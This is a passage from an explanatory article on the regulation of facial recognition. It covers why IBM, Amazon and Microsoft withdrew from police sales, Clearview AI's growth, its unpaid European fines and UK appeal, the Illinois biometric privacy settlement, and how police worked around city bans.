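| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition | One year, to give Congress time | Extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | A national law | Extended the ban to its Azure OpenAI service in 2024 |

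None of the three companies appears to have formally reversed its policy, but the policies are narrower than headlines suggested. IBM said the British system, which serves police and immigration officers, was not "general-purpose" and did not support mass surveillance. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images. Amazon said this did not breach its pause.

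### Who supplied the police before 2020

There are no reliable public figures for each supplier's share of the police market, but the best-known specialists were NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and Cognitec of Germany. Many departments bought algorithms through DataWorks Plus, an American company that builds them into police databases. Detroit police, for example, used a DataWorks Plus system with algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing, a Colorado company. In January 2020, they wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search on that system.

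The companies that withdrew played a much smaller role. Microsoft did not supply facial recognition to any American police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon, and police in Orlando had already ended a trial of Amazon's Rekognition software in 2019. CNBC reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that facial recognition had not earned IBM significant revenue. Their withdrawal therefore probably affected few departments' choice of supplier.

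They also don't show that large companies in general held back. NEC has more than 100,000 employees and continued to sell. Idemia specialises in identification, so leaving would have cost it much more than it cost Amazon. Leaving government-insured mortgages would similarly have cost specialist lenders more than large banks. That explanation fits NEC less well, since it has many other businesses.

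Axon, the largest American seller of police body cameras, is a better example of a company that gave up something valuable. In 2019, it declined to add facial recognition to cameras that many departments already used. Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition* reports that Axon cited concerns about surveillance, accuracy and racially biased algorithms. None of these concerns was about what the law required. But in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

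### Whether legal doubt explains the withdrawals

The announcements came within three weeks of the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, during nationwide protests against police racism. By then, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned against Amazon's police sales for two years, Amazon employees had objected, and shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, two days after Floyd's death. IBM had a particular problem with accuracy. Its software misclassified almost 35 percent of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, according to research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru cited by Consumer Reports.

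Protest and reputation explain the timing better than legal doubt, because the law had been much the same a year earlier. Critics quoted in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (Thorbecke, 2020) called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt". Calling for legislation also helps a company under pressure, because it moves the argument to Congress, and any resulting law would bind competitors too.

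The companies' later actions are more informative. When Amazon's year ran out without a federal law, it extended the pause with no end date. If it had mainly wanted to know the rules, it might have set new conditions instead. Microsoft had supported a Washington State law that set fairly clear conditions for police use of the technology, but it made no exception for its home state when the law took effect. Clear local rules were evidently not enough to bring it back. A company that feared inconsistent state laws might still have waited for a national one, so legal doubt may have played some part.

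Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* reports Smith's view that the three companies' decisions would have less effect if others did not follow. Smith himself warned that responsible companies might leave the market to those unwilling to take a stand. Clearview was the obvious candidate to take their place.

### How Clearview finds faces and customers

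Clearview's software copies photos from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers describing its geometry. When an officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, the software looks for similar vectors and returns the matching photos with links to the pages they came from. These pages can reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name, as Hamilton (2026) points out in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, an opinion for a federal appeals court.

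Clearview's product is different from the one Amazon withdrew. The Oregon sheriff's office used Rekognition to search its own mug shots, so it could identify only people it had already booked. Clearview can identify someone with no police record. A department that lost access to Rekognition could replace it more directly with a product from NEC or Idemia.

Most figures for Clearview's growth come from the company. The first row of the table is from the New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill that made Clearview widely known.

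| Date | Photos in the database | Reported police use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Over 3 billion | More than 600 agencies in the previous year |
| January 2021 | – | More than 2,400 agencies |
| March 2023 | About 30 billion | Nearly a million searches |
| October 2025 | Over 60 billion | – |

Clearview had spread widely before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew. Leaked records that BuzzFeed News published in 2021 list 1,803 public bodies whose staff had used or tested it by February 2020, four months before the withdrawals. Many of these users were officers on free trials, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge. Nashville's airport police started using it in May 2020, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. The number of agencies using Clearview appears to have quadrupled in the year of the withdrawals, but there is no good evidence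 that the withdrawals caused this growth.

Clearview has a worse record on privacy than on accuracy. The Dutch data protection authority found that the company had no legal basis for its database and had ignored two people's requests to see their data. But its algorithm ranked among the best in US government tests in 2021, and the trial judge in the American litigation noted that its database had helped to solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused. A police department that cared about false matches could have had a good reason to choose Clearview over a supplier that respected privacy more.

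### European fines that nobody has collected

Since 2021, European regulators have repeatedly found that Clearview broke the GDPR or its British equivalent. The dates and sums below come mostly from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, which covers France, Italy and Greece, and from Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

| Country | Date | Penalty or order |
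|---|---|---|
| France | December 2021 | Order to stop and to delete data within two months |
| France | October 2022 and May 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million and an enforcement notice |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| Austria | May 2023 | Order to erase the complainant's data, no fine |
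| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if violations continue |

Clearview's fines in the EU total €95.7 million, or just over €100 million with the maximum additional Dutch penalty. By April 2025 the company had paid nothing, according to a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia.

Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI* quotes its chief legal officer as saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch fine was "unenforceable". The claim about enforcement is stronger than the claim that the GDPR does not apply. A regulator can normally collect a fine by seizing local assets, but Clearview has none, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines. In 2025 the Italian regulator was still working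 with the US Federal Trade Commission just to notify Clearview formally of a fine from 2022.

Amazon or Microsoft would have to pay the same fine in full, since both have offices, data centres and large revenues in Europe. Clearview can ignore it as long as it stays out of Europe, though it may be giving up a valuable market by doing so. The fines keep Clearview from selling in Europe, but they don't keep European faces out of its database.

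Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run the company. The Dutch authority said it was considering penalising directors personally. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that executives could in theory face prison. That risk matters to executives who want to travel to Europe, even if the company has nothing to lose there.

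A clearer rule has not solved the problem. Since February 2025, the AI Act has explicitly prohibited systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet, which closely describes Clearview's method. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but for an SME it is the lower of the two. If Clearview counted as an SME and had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be €1.4 million, far less than it already owes under the GDPR.

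### The dispute over whether British law applies

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested its fine at length, and judges there have disagreed about whether the law covers the company. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had no power to issue the fine or the order against Clearview. The Upper Tribunal reversed most of that decision in October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that the Upper Tribunal found Clearview's processing was related to monitoring UK residents' behaviour, and that serving foreign police did not exempt the company from the law.

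Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions, relying on a submission by the charity Privacy International, which supports the regulator:

- Does Clearview itself monitor people in the UK?
- If not, is its processing related to monitoring by its customers?
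- If so, does it escape the law because those customers are foreign states?

If the court answers yes to the first question, the appeal fails. If it answers no, Clearview would still need to win on one of the other two questions. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if the regulator wins, a tribunal will still have to decide whether the 2022 fine was justified.

This is real ambiguity about a law's scope, and it has protected Clearview for more than four years. But ambiguity can't be the main reason Clearview keeps collecting European faces. In the Netherlands, Clearview did not object to the regulator's decision and went on as before, although the regulator says it can no longer appeal. A final British ruling would make the law clearer, but it would not give the regulator anything to seize.

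Clearview seems to fear an order to delete data more than a fine. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argued such an order could end its business. In the French case, its chief executive at the time said the company could not tell which people in its database lived in France. If that is true, complying fully in one country could mean deleting photos from many other countries.

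### The Illinois law and a company that could not pay

Clearview is subject to American courts, but it does not have enough money to pay the damages it could owe there. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue private companies that use their facial geometry without consent, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The plaintiffs suing Clearview used confidential company documents to estimate that it was worth about $225 million in January 2024, and the trial court accepted the figure. At $1,000 each, claims by 225,000 people would equal that value, and Illinois has more than 12 million residents.

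In May 2022, Clearview settled a case brought by the ACLU. It agreed to a permanent ban on giving private companies access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois law, and to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers once included private businesses, but since the settlement they have been only government agencies and their contractors.

A separate class action on behalf of everyone in the database was harder to settle. Facebook had paid $650 million in a similar case and Google $100 million, but the mediator, a retired judge, concluded that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. The parties instead agreed that the victims would receive the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the estimated valuation, or a share of its revenue. Clearview made no further commitment to limit its business.

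Clearview thus resembles Shavell's judgment-proof firm, which risks no more than it owns. The settlement also created an odd incentive, because victims would be paid more if Clearview grew. Class members filed sixteen objections, and Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that 23 state attorneys general also opposed the deal. Two objectors appealed, and on 13 July 2026 the appeals court vacated the deal's approval because people outside Illinois, California, New York and Virginia would have received much less than the others and nobody had represented them separately in the negotiations. The court saw no inherent problem with payment in equity. In another case, a California jury is due to hear claims against Clearview from 1 March 2027.

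Hamilton's opinion also contains evidence that Clearview responds to some clear rules. When new state privacy laws required it, the company either extended its opt-out programme to the state, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there. The objectors could not identify any statute that its current practices clearly violated. An opt-out does little harm to Clearview's business, since few people are likely to use it, whereas the French order to delete data threatened its whole product. Clearview has not followed every clear rule, and its record suggests that it complies when a rule is also enforceable against it and does little harm to its business.

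### What happened where police faced a ban

Rules can also apply to the police who use the technology. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator has warned organisations in the Netherlands that using it is illegal. A police force has local assets, so it can't avoid paying a fine the way a foreign company might. This may be one reason Clearview says it has no customers in the EU.

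Bans in American cities reduced direct use but did not always end it. Douglas MacMillan reported in the Washington Post in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department after their city banned the technology in 2020. These numbers are small, but they include only recorded searches, and there are no good figures on use before the bans.

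New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to request searches in violent crime cases, provided they reported on the searches. Official requests were rare. But from 2023 a private non-profit, Project NOLA, ran live facial recognition on its own camera network and sent alerts to officers' phones, until the police chief suspended the alerts in 2025. Although the city's rules were reasonably clear about what its police could request, use moved to an organisation that did not have to follow the same procedure.

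These local rules do not apply to federal agencies. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement is also a customer. Clearview is developing a broader product, and a prototype described in September 2026 could follow a face search with automated research into the person's background and associates.
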